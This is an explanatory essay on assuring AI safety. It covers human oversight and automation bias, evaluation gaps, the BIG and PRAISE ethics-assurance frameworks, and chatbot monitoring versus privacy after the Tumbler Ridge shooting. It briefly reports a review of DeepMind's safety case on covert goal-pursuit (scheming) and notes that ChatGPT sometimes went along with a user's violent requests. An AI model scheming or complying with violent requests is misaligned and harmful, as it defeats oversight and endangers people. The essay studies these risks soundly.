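A careful STPA could have found the same danger, because it includes considering what happens when nobody gives a drug that a patient needs. But the analysts would have to know that prescriptions often come late, and they wouldn't learn that from a procedure manual. FRAM's weakness is that it doesn't distinguish good adjustments from bad ones. Furniss and colleagues deliberately set aside failures and did not measure harm, so their study cannot show which shortcuts are safe. It also covers only one unit, with one nurse as the clinician most closely involved in the analysis.

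### Can a person catch the machine's mistakes?

Many safety arguments for AI rely on a person to catch its errors. The intensive care study gives one reason for doubt, since even trained nurses checking other nurses vary their effort with workload and trust. Kroll and colleagues are blunter, and call people generally ineffective as backups to automation. They cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who explained in 1983 that people who are not actively in control grow complacent and lose track of the situation. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a safety driver aboard, and footage from inside the car revealed gaps in the driver's ability to take over. (The driver also took much of the blame.)

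In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the experimenters had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, and even the most experienced got only about 45% right.

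That was one task, with a higher error rate than any hospital should accept from a real product. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the stronger of the two alone, the combination tended to do better when that was the person and worse when it was the AI. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so if the pattern holds, human review may now lower accuracy on more tasks.

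Oversight is still useful, because a person can do things that accuracy scores don't measure, such as switching off a tool that has plainly gone wrong. But the common practice of multiplying the tool's miss rate by the person's can overstate the benefit. Suppose the ward's tool misses 20% of deteriorating patients, and a nurse working without it would also miss 20%. Multiplying these rates suggests that both would miss only 4% of these patients, which assumes that the nurse looks just as hard when the tool raises no alert. If the lack of an alert reassures the nurse, who then misses half of the patients the tool missed, the figure is 10%. A safety case that relies on the nurse therefore needs evidence about how the nurse and the tool perform together.

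### Which layers do evaluators test?

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew on Leveson's system safety to propose a framework with three layers. Capability evaluation tests the AI system and its technical parts. Human interaction evaluation studies how the system affects its users and how well they and the system perform together. Systemic impact evaluation looks at the institutions, economy and environment around the system and its users.

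Their example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model makes factual errors. Finding out whether people believe the errors takes a study of users, because belief depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output. The effect on public trust in the news depends partly on whether there are fact-checkers and authoritative sources. For the ward tool, the corresponding questions are how many deteriorating patients it flags in old records, whether nurses who have it call doctors sooner, and whether hospitals that buy it cut their night staff.

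Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". They surveyed the evaluations available in October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the search to more than 200 evaluations published from 2018 to the end of 2023, and again found few that studied users or wider effects. The exceptions clustered around certain risks, such as environmental damage and loss of human autonomy. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues suggest that convenience is partly responsible, because AI developers know and like automated benchmarks, and outsiders can easily test a model through its public interface but can't see its training data or filters.

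Developers' reporting lacks detail even on the capability layer. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. The researchers scored the detail of each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics that someone can assess without a particular use in mind, including bias, privacy and energy use. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers found the outside sources by searching for evaluations, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. The method less easily explains the fall in developers' reporting on bias and environmental costs. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if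 regulation forces us".

More recent work suggests that the imbalance persists. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says that current evaluations still focus on the outputs of isolated models, and notes that fixed tests cannot capture harms that build up over a long exchange. Studies of users cost more and take longer, and they may be out of date when the next model is released. But a developer who skips them has no direct evidence for any claim that depends on how people behave.

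### What organisations do with bad news

The vendor in the ward example had no way to hear about missed patients. Real organisations often have the information but fail to act on it. Kroll and colleagues looked for causes of this kind in past disasters and grouped them into six lessons that they think the AI industry has not learned.

Two of these have already come up. Safe components do not make a safe system, and organisations push hard decisions down to operators who cannot really control the outcome. The others concern how organisations see risk and what they reward:

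- They underestimate risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but managers had grown used to flying with known defects.
- Incentives favour growth. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. It worked differently in the airliner, and pilots did not know about key differences before the fatal crashes.
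- They are always in a rush. The US Navy cut safety work from an overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to get it back to sea, and later lost it.
- They discourage bad news. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank found that rising interest rates would hurt its bond holdings, and the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later.

The Challenger and Boeing accounts rest on detailed investigations, but nobody has established for certain why the Scorpion sank. Kroll and colleagues also chose cases that ended badly. Many companies rush their work and dislike bad news without causing a disaster, and without counting them, no one can say how much these habits raise the risk. The lessons work best as questions for an analysis like the one on the ward, such as whether an incident form ever reaches someone who can change the threshold, and what that person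 would stand to lose by changing it.

Kroll and colleagues are also sceptical of easy remedies, such as appointing an official critic. This does little if everyone treats the criticism as a formality, and they cite experiments in which assigned devil's advocates had limited effect. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. They see more promise in a practice that large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and once a service exceeds that limit, engineers can hold back new features. Managers can usually overrule the engineers, but companies deliberately make this difficult. The practice works because downtime hurts the company itself. Where the harm falls on outsiders, they expect that regulators will have to apply pressure.

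### Dangerous in any setting

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) uses the same ideas to criticise the first *International AI Safety Report*, the most prominent official survey of the field, which 96 experts wrote ahead of a summit in Paris. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as filters and a user interface, but does not include the user. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that these definitions lead readers towards technical fixes and away from staff training, working procedures or a ban on certain uses.

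Dobbe uses weather forecasting to show that a model's accuracy does not determine whether its use is safe. Forecasting models are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Conversely, a perfectly accurate face recogniser can help a government persecute a minority. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because nobody can call a model safe without saying where it will be used, and that many safety-critical jobs should go to simpler systems.

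He acknowledges that the report recognises the need for system safety approaches, though not in its summary. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), accepts part of the point about testing, namely that some faults in AI agents may appear only in real use, so tests before release are inadequate for finding them.

Dobbe's argument works well for the ward tool but is less convincing for capabilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere. Suppose a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. No ward manager would stand between that model and its users, and the developer could not recall the model's weights once it had published them. In STPA's terms, the developer may be the only controller able to act before the hazard exists, so it needs to know what the model can do. This is the argument for the upstream assurance that McDermid and colleagues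 describe. Kroll and colleagues go further than Dobbe and reject questions about risk "from AI" in itself, but that position is difficult to defend for a capability that testers can measure today.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe with respect to a particular risk if it cannot do the dangerous task in such a test, but is not necessarily dangerous if it can. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be no help to a beginner in a laboratory. A model's failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, because rewording a prompt can change its score considerably.

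As models improve, fewer of them will fail these tests, and developers will more often need to find out what people can do with the model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes measuring this as harmful capability uplift. In a biology trial, for example, researchers could give beginners a harmless laboratory task that requires skills similar to those needed for a harmful one, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. This would be a study of how people interact with the model, even though the risk does not depend on any particular workplace.

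## How can one argument cover safety, privacy and equity?

A careful developer accumulates test results, a hazard analysis, user studies, a privacy assessment and a bias audit. Different specialists usually write these documents, and conflicts between them can go unnoticed even when each one is sound. For example, the safety engineers on a driverless taxi may add cameras to cover a blind spot after the privacy team has approved a design without them. In that case, nobody has decided whether the extra safety justifies the extra filming.

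The BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument by Habli and colleagues is the fullest proposal for combining such evidence in a single safety case. It is balanced because developers weigh safety together with other ethical concerns, and integrated because they link the ethical claims to the engineering ones. It is grounded because they follow established safety practice, such as starting from hazards and putting more effort into bigger risks.

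### From ethics down to training data

BIG has four modules, each with its own claim:

- Ethics: using the system is ethically acceptable in its intended setting.
- System safety: the whole system, such as a ferry with its sensors and crew, stays safe enough throughout its life.
- Purpose-specific model: a model trained for one job, such as recognising pedestrians, meets the safety requirements that the system's engineers set for it.
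- General-purpose model: the capabilities of a model such as a large language model do not cause unacceptable outcomes.

The ethics argument depends on one or more system arguments, and each of those depends on arguments about the models inside the system. Developers often adapt a general-purpose model to a particular job, and the argument about the adapted model can then depend on the argument about the general-purpose model.

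Requirements pass down through the modules. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to look for wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. Another is that they send crews to a fire that doesn't exist and have too few left for a real one. To control these hazards, the engineers require the service to find 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area, locate each one within 200 metres, and warn the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. The service must not raise more false alarms than the existing one, which averages 52 a month. The network's developers use these figures to set requirements for the model, and then work out what training data it needs to meet them.

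Evidence about one component can change the arguments that depend on it. Suppose the finished network finds only 90% of fires. The system's engineers could add another source of warnings, such as a watchtower. If they can't, the ethics argument has to account for the higher residual risk, because the people who live near the forest will bear it. The ethics argument can also change the requirements for the system and its components. If most of the missed fires are near poor villages, an overall target of 95% is no longer good enough, and the developers need a target for each area.

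Habli and colleagues put ethics at the top of a safety case. They reason that protecting people from harm is itself an ethical duty, and that safety often depends on other values. For instance, a nurse who isn't free to overrule a ward tool can't act as a check on it, so a weak argument that the nurse has autonomy also weakens the argument that the tool is safe.

Habli and colleagues draw all this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A GSN diagram is a kind of tree with the main claim, called a goal, at the top. Lines connect it to smaller goals until each branch ends in evidence. Other boxes define terms, describe the setting, and explain why the smaller goals support the larger one. For the hospital shuttle, "acceptably safe to carry visitors" would be a goal, the ring road in daylight would be context, and the 1,000 track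 trials would be evidence. BIG is a template, so a developer has to supply the details and all the evidence.

The general-purpose module is the least mature. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. When Habli and colleagues published BIG in March 2025, they noted that such arguments had not yet had independent scrutiny. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) now provides some. It examines Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and enough awareness of its own situation to do so, and uses tests to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of them. The reviewers praise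 the case as unusually transparent about its structure and about what could defeat it. But the case covers a single danger, so it would fill only part of the module.

### Three tables and a test

BIG's ethics module uses a method called PRAISE. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) builds this method from four principles of medical ethics: bring benefit, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Transparency supports these principles, because nobody can check claims about them without enough accurate, relevant and understandable information.

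The arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy each produce a table (or "matrix") with entries for every affected group. In the benefits table, developers record what kind of benefit a group gets, how likely it is and how much it matters to that group. They need evidence for these entries because "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", as Porter and colleagues quote from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Most regulators ask for less, generally requiring proof that a product is safe enough but not that it benefits anyone.

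The harm table lists the residual risks, with their likelihood and severity. Besides physical injury, the risks include distress, invasions of privacy, discrimination, lost work and damage to the environment.

The autonomy table covers fewer people, mainly those immediately around the system. A system can constrain their autonomy by nudging or deceiving them, acting on considerations they would not endorse, operating without their informed consent, or leaving them no way to stop it. Where it is impractical for individuals to consent, Porter and colleagues accept that a trustworthy regulator may consent for them.

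The justice argument uses all three tables to support the claim that benefits, residual risks and constraints are distributed equitably. A large total benefit is not enough, because one group may receive it while another bears the risk.

The whole argument has to pass one test, which is that "affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy" the system. The test comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An objection is reasonable only if a person could press it while looking for terms that others, looking for the same thing, could accept. A resident probably has such an objection if the taxis make their street more dangerous so that commuters elsewhere can travel more cheaply, but probably not if they just dislike the taxis' colour.

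### The robo-taxi at the railway station

Porter and colleagues apply PRAISE to an imaginary fleet of robo-taxis that takes people from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The table below combines their three tables. They don't assign every risk and constraint to a group, so some placements in the combined table are illustrative.

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Constraints on autonomy |
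|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier travel, perhaps lower fares | Injury, anxiety, misuse of personal data | The car may collect other passengers against their wishes |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, filming by the cars, worse detection of some groups | The cars may change how they use the streets |
| Human taxi drivers | None yet | Loss of work | They share the road with cars they may be unable to stop |
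| Workers who build and run the cars | Pay | Exploitation in the supply chain | Possible during production |
| Developer and operator | Revenue | Financial, legal and reputational loss | Not assessed |
| City council | Efficiency, lower costs | None named | Not assessed |

The first step is JG3 (justice goal 3), in which developers remove combinations of roles that no group should have to accept. No group may bear only risk, bear risk for a minimal benefit without compensation, or have its autonomy unduly constrained. The taxi drivers' row fails because they may lose their work and gain nothing. The pedestrians' row is doubtful if they get only slightly safer streets. The operator could pay to retrain the drivers, and the council could redesign the streets so that pedestrians gain more. If nobody can make a row acceptable, Porter and colleagues hold that the service should not go ahead as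 planned.

JG4 requires that the service does not entrench existing inequality. A single row for all passengers can hide inequality among them. If the cars have no ramp, passengers in wheelchairs get none of the convenience that the row records. Low-income residents may also lose out if the robo-taxis displace cheaper transport, so that residents have to go further to find it. The analysts therefore have to look for subgroups within each row, and may have to change the cars, the service or the streets.

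The last step, JG5, is to reach agreement through reflective equilibrium, a procedure associated with the philosopher John Rawls. A team from several disciplines meets the affected groups or their representatives. They go back and forth between their intuitive judgements, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal facts, adjusting the plan until it fits them all. Suppose a resident feels it is wrong for the cars to film front gardens. The principle of consent supports the resident, but an engineer explains that the cars need to detect children running out of gardens. The group might agree that the cars should process those images without storing them, then find that investigators would need them after a crash, so the group would have to reconsider the plan. They stop when everyone can accept the result without making an unpalatable compromise.

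In the authors' example, the parties agree on five conditions. The council publishes air quality measurements and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. The operating area is modified for vulnerable passengers and pedestrians. The developer and the operator guarantee users' privacy. Residents are consulted again about whether the cars are changing their daily habits, and the taxi drivers get retraining or other jobs.

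JG5 ends in an actual agreement, but the main test is whether people could reasonably reject the plan. A worn-out residents' group might agree to a plan it could reasonably reject, and a taxi firm might refuse a fair one. Porter and colleagues say that an assurance case gives defeasible reasons for a claim, meaning reasons that new evidence or argument can overturn. On that view, the agreement is good evidence, but not proof, that the plan passes the test.

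### What happened with a real system

The documented trial of PRAISE on a real product involved Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients for routine conversations, such as a check-up after cataract surgery. Dora was in routine use in Britain's National Health Service when *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reported first results. In one study, Dora flagged 94% of the patients an ophthalmologist thought needed attention, and cleared 86% of those the ophthalmologist thought did not.

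Researchers from York and staff of Dora's developer, Ufonia, went through the method in four workshops. They found good evidence that patients gained convenience and hospitals saved money. The effects on clinicians were much less certain. Dora might free them for more skilled work, or it might burn them out by leaving them only the difficult cases. Trainees could lose practice in routine calls. Hospitals decide whether to use Dora, so individual clinicians have little say, but they could still be blamed for its mistakes. The team also found a conflict that would have been easy to miss. Dora is valuable partly because it can call 80 patients at once, but that also means a clinician can't step into each call.

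Patients who couldn't use Dora, for instance because they spoke no English, missed out on its calls but might still benefit from the staff time the calls freed. In one cataract service, the average wait for follow-up had been six weeks, and the target after Dora's introduction was three to four. The team suggested offering a human call to anyone who wanted one, providing a number to ring with concerns, and clarifying what clinicians are responsible for.

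Porter and colleagues had said in advance that the method would succeed if it was practicable, revealed issues that other methods miss, and led to concrete changes that made a system's effects more equitable. The Dora study meets the first condition, and Kaas and colleagues say it meets the second. On the third, they report suggestions but don't show that anyone adopted them or that they helped.

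The larger weakness is that the team did this work without patient representatives, frontline clinicians or regulators, who were to join only in later workshops. It nonetheless concluded that most patients would have no reason to object to Dora. It also found no clear failure at JG3, but it assumed that the constraints on clinicians were not "undue", a question it had left open. Kaas and colleagues rightly call the results interim.

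Few worked cases have followed. The University of York's guide, *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, names Dora as the method's practical evaluation, and *The BIG Argument*, also from York, lists no completed cases. In 2025, Feakins and colleagues used BIG to appraise methods for assuring general-purpose models in safety-critical settings. This tests BIG's usefulness as a framework, but it doesn't fill in the template for a product. Habli and colleagues themselves describe the need for case studies as urgent.

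### Is privacy in the right place?

Equity has the highest place in PRAISE, since the justice argument directly supports the main claim. Safety and privacy share the table of harms.

This benefits privacy because developers have to say whose privacy is at risk, how likely an intrusion is and how serious it would be, and they must keep monitoring the risk after launch. They also have to consider pedestrians as well as passengers.

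But a table of harms captures only part of what people mean by privacy. A resident whom the cars film every morning may suffer no injury or loss but still object that nobody asked for permission. That objection is about consent, which belongs in the autonomy table. The autonomy table mostly covers people near the system, though, so it may leave out someone in another country whose photograph helped train the pedestrian detector.

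Porter and colleagues list filming of pedestrians among the robo-taxi's risks, but the privacy guarantee in their illustrative agreement covers only users. In the Dora study, the corresponding risk to patients appears as "data security", and the team judged that the developer's failure analysis helped to manage it. Secure storage keeps outsiders from seeing a patient's answers, but the patient may still object to what the hospital and the developer do with them.

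A simple repair would be to list privacy under both harm and autonomy. Porter and colleagues already list non-discrimination under both harm and justice, because discrimination is an injustice even when it causes no harm, but is practical to manage as a hazard. The autonomy entry for privacy would cover anyone whose information the system uses. Developers would then have to address intrusion and consent separately, so a good answer to one could not hide a bad answer to the other.

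### Choosing the goals, or writing the rules

Under PRAISE, every developer uses the same structure, and affected people are asked to help fill it in. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, prefer to build the structure from the bottom up. A project team chooses its own ethical goals, acts on them and justifies what it has done, repeating this cycle from the first plan until the system is updated or retired. Templates come later, once several teams have arrived at similar arguments or developers and affected people have worked out a template together.

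One example is a hypothetical hospital tool that predicts which incoming patients will deteriorate. The team starts with the goal of advancing health equity, and then has to specify the tool, the setting and what it means by equity. It may also want the tool's results to be explainable, so that patients can give informed consent to treatment. The team can treat either fairness or explainability as part of the other, treat them as equals, or make a separate case for each. Under PRAISE, justice would be at the top of the argument whichever option the team preferred.

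Burr and Leslie explain particularly well how evidence is connected to a claim. Suppose the team says that its model is fair because training included a mathematical fairness constraint, and shows that the model satisfies it. This proves little until somebody explains why that constraint, out of the many available, is the right one for this hospital. The missing step, which philosophers call a warrant, might be that a representative group of patients and experts chose the constraint after discussion. Without a warrant, a bias audit can be accurate and still use the wrong measure.

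Teams that are free to choose their goals may choose comfortable ones. A company could write an excellent case about explainability and never mention privacy. Burr and Leslie also discuss a broader worry, that companies will use ethical assurance for "ethics washing", to cover for unethical projects. They reply that critics can find the gaps in a written argument, and that having to document decisions throughout a project makes superficial work harder. This reply is persuasive only if outsiders see the document and have time to read it. Burr and Leslie want plain-language versions for the public and fuller versions for auditors, which would help. They answer the complaint that assurance is too much work for a small organisation by saying that low-risk projects can do much less of it.

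A fixed structure like that of PRAISE makes it harder to forget an awkward subject, but it can still leave subjects out. Porter and colleagues deliberately omit responsibility from PRAISE, for example, because they think it needs a separate argument.

*Fair by design* (2024) uses an open-source tool to build a case for the single claim that a clinical decision-support system is fair. *E-LENS* (2025) starts from users' ethical requirements and treats the argument about an AI model as part of a wider argument about the safety of the whole system. This reverses the order in BIG, where the system's safety supports a claim about ethics.

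None of these arguments specifies what a machine should do at a particular moment. For that, Habli and colleagues suggest SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Their example is a robot that helps people with limited movement get dressed at home and controls the heating, curtains and lights. A support team can check remotely that it is working. Developers and the people affected start with broad concerns such as privacy, dignity and autonomy, and refine them into precise rules. They write the rules in a formal language and use software to look for conflicts and redundancies.

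Suppose one rule lets the support team look through the robot's camera whenever the user falls, and another forbids any camera view while the user is undressed. Both are sensible, but they conflict if the user falls while dressing. Software can detect this conflict before the robot enters anyone's home, but people still have to decide which rule takes priority. They might allow a voice call first and the camera only if nobody answers. SLEEC rules therefore usefully supplement PRAISE and address privacy explicitly. They don't replace the justice argument, because a robot could obey every rule and still be available only to the rich.

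### What the tables cannot settle

Engineers can count collisions, but there is no agreed way to measure how severe a privacy invasion or a clinician's loss of autonomy is, or to decide how much of either is tolerable. Porter and colleagues call this the main practical limitation of PRAISE. Kaas and colleagues add that even with good measures, there would be no common scale, like money, for comparing a patient's health with a doctor's professional skill.

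Porter and colleagues reply that developers can record the uncertainty in the tables and that participants can consider it at JG5. They also insist that PRAISE is an aid to human judgement and that nobody should turn it into an algorithm or a checklist. That answer is fair, but it means that two competent groups could start from the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts, so a regulator would need to see their reasoning as well as their conclusion.

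Critics also doubt the principles themselves. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) grants that principles give developers a common vocabulary, but warns that AI development differs significantly from medicine, where this approach has been influential. Porter and colleagues respond to a harsher critic, Munn, who calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. They point out that PRAISE defines its terms, has a place for engineering evidence and includes a step for resolving conflicts. They can only hope that regulators will increasingly adopt ethical requirements, and until that happens a company can still go ahead with a plan that fails at JG3.

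Unequal power is a more immediate problem at JG5, because the developer and operator usually have more money and expertise than the residents. Rawls's solution was to have people reason behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know their place in society. Porter and colleagues doubt that people in a real meeting can do this. They propose instead that everyone commit to finding terms they could justify to all, that the most vulnerable groups be adequately represented, and that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion focused on that aim. They add that if powerful parties dominate the decision to others' disadvantage, the others can reasonably reject it.

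These safeguards are sensible but weak, because the company may well be the one choosing the representatives and paying the ethicist. The ethicist would have more influence with the right to record a dissent in the safety case, where a regulator would read it.

All of this assumes that the tables include the right groups. Porter and colleagues ask whether the robo-taxi's tables should include the people who mine its minerals, make its chips and label its training images, as well as future generations who will live with its environmental effects. They don't settle the question. Including everyone could make the analysis unmanageable, but they warn that narrowing it can become "wilful myopia". The Dora team, for example, left out environmental damage for reasons of scope.

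The choice of which groups to include can decide the outcome. If the miners face serious danger for little pay, a table that includes them may fail at JG3, and removing them may let it pass without any change to the taxis. Developers should therefore have to record which groups they considered and left out, and why, so that somebody can challenge the omission.

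## When does more safety mean less privacy?

Many safety measures don't reduce anyone's privacy. The hospital shuttle can slow down beside a parked ambulance without collecting any information about the person behind it. But monitoring usually does reduce privacy, because some hazards in an open setting appear only when people use the system, and a record of those hazards is usually a record of people too. A taxi company that studies near misses has to keep footage of the pedestrians its cars nearly hit, and a hospital that wants to know which patients its ward tool missed has to give somebody a list of patients.

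The overlap is greatest with chatbots, because words that signal a hazard may also be the most private thing a user has ever written. Someone who types about killing a colleague might be planning it, drafting a thriller or having a bad week. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a message can look harmless alone but become worrying as part of a pattern across one long conversation or several. To detect such a pattern, a company has to keep a user's chats and connect them, which exposes far more than checking each message and deleting it. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does not remove the need for monitoring, because the model's safety performance can degrade over long exchanges, as Gizmodo reported OpenAI has acknowledged.

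OpenAI monitors ChatGPT conversations in stages, each covering fewer people than the one before but exposing more about each of them. Software scans what users write and flags some of it. Trained staff review the flagged passage, the conversation around it and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case to colleagues for deeper investigation. If those colleagues find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company tells the police.

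### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, a town in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2026) summarised. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

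On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account only after her name became public. Its system for spotting banned users who come back had missed her. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) quotes a journalist from the magazine Mother Jones who had read large parts of her chats and said that ChatGPT sometimes refused her violent requests and sometimes went along with them. OpenAI did not answer the journalist's question about whether its software ever flagged the second account.

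O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, described a looser rule for reporting users to the police. Reviewers no longer need to see a user discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before they treat the risk as imminent. Under this rule, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", and Global News could not get an exact date from the company. If the rule changed before the shooting, as her phrase suggests, OpenAI apparently did not recheck the accounts it had banned under the old one. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter published by the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines (2026).

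The account so far rests on what OpenAI has confirmed or journalists have reported, but the lawsuits allege more. British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026, after victims and their families had filed their own suits. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It also alleges that one telephone call could have prevented the killings. No court has tested either claim. The second will be hard to prove, because eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and nobody knows what the police would have done after a call.

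In a separate matter, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), the company did not comply, so the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. In October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigators are examining whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately in its replies, including whether those replies might have influenced behaviour, but not whether OpenAI should have called the police.

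### A hundred planners among 100 million users

The people who handled the flag the summer before the shooting had to pick it out from other flags. Simple arithmetic shows how hard that can be, even though the flag looks like an obvious warning in hindsight.

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot in a year and 100 of them are planning violence. An excellent detector finds 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

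- true alarms: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- false alarms: 0.001 × 99,999,900 ≈ 100,000

The chance that a flagged user is really planning violence is 99 ÷ 100,099, or about one in a thousand. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When the people a detector is looking for are very rare, even a tiny error rate among everybody else produces far more false alarms than correct ones. For half of its alarms to be real, this detector could wrongly flag only about one user in a million.

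No company could send all those names to the police, so human reviewers check the alarms first. Suppose they recognise 80% of the real planners flagged to them and wrongly report 1% of the other flagged users. The company could also raise the detector's threshold, so that it flags users only on stronger signs. Suppose this cuts false alarms to 0.01% of users, but the detector finds only 70% of planners.

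| | Planners reported | Planners missed | Innocent users whose chats staff read | Innocent users reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every alarm | 99 | 1 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Review every alarm | 79 | 21 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher threshold, then review | 56 | 44 | 10,000 | 100 |

Staff review cuts false reports a hundredfold, but it misses 20 more planners and requires staff to read the chats of 100,000 people who did nothing wrong. The higher threshold protects most of those people but misses another 23 planners. Going back to the lower threshold would catch those 23, but for each of them, staff would read about 3,900 more innocent people's chats and report about 39 more innocent people. Somebody who thinks a police visit is a minor nuisance will accept that trade-off, but it looks worse to anyone who has reason to fear armed officers at the door.

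At ten minutes each, 100,000 reviews would keep about nine people busy for a year, so a large company can't plausibly claim that the cost of wages is why it sets a high threshold.

The 80% figure is probably too high. A reviewer who sees a thousand harmless cases for every real one may stop checking carefully, like the nurse on the ward who has answered a dozen false alerts. Planners can also change their wording or move to another chatbot once they know someone is watching.

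In the Tumbler Ridge case, the detector flagged the account in June 2025, and the staff who reviewed it found it alarming enough to ban. The failure came at the last step, when OpenAI applied its threshold for calling the police and did not call them. A better detector would not have changed that decision, although it might have caught the second account.

### What companies publish

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not give a figure for earlier quarters, or say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to an arrest, or how many conversations it had drawn them from. O'Leary's letter mentions "hundreds of millions of users", so the company reported roughly one user in a million, or fewer. Nobody outside the company can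 tell from this whether its threshold for referral is too high or too low, because they don't know how many of the people it reported were dangerous.

Much remains in doubt about one of the cases OpenAI cited in support of its referrals, even though the details are public. A Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Monitoring may have prevented a murder, but the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, disclosing less information may have hurt the suspect, because the replies might have helped him.

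OpenAI's figures on child abuse are much larger. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, in the first half of 2026. The number of offenders may differ because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one image, as it explained in an earlier report. The gap is partly because software can match files against known abuse images with little doubt, but there is no similar list for detecting murder plans.

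Police also ask OpenAI for user data. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files and 28 emergency requests, up from 75 and 10 in the previous six months. It disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 earlier content requests but only one of the 10 earlier emergency requests.

None of these figures shows how many innocent users' chats the staff read, the fourth column of the table above. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. The number of conversations reviewed and the outcomes for the people OpenAI reported would be more informative than either.

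### Does watching stop people asking for help?

Monitoring can reduce people's privacy, and it could also lead to deaths if it frightens them away from asking for help. Direct evidence about chatbots is scarce, but researchers have studied similar situations.

Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after the extent of American intelligence agencies' internet monitoring became public in June 2013. Reading these articles is lawful, and the readers who stayed away were presumably not terrorists.

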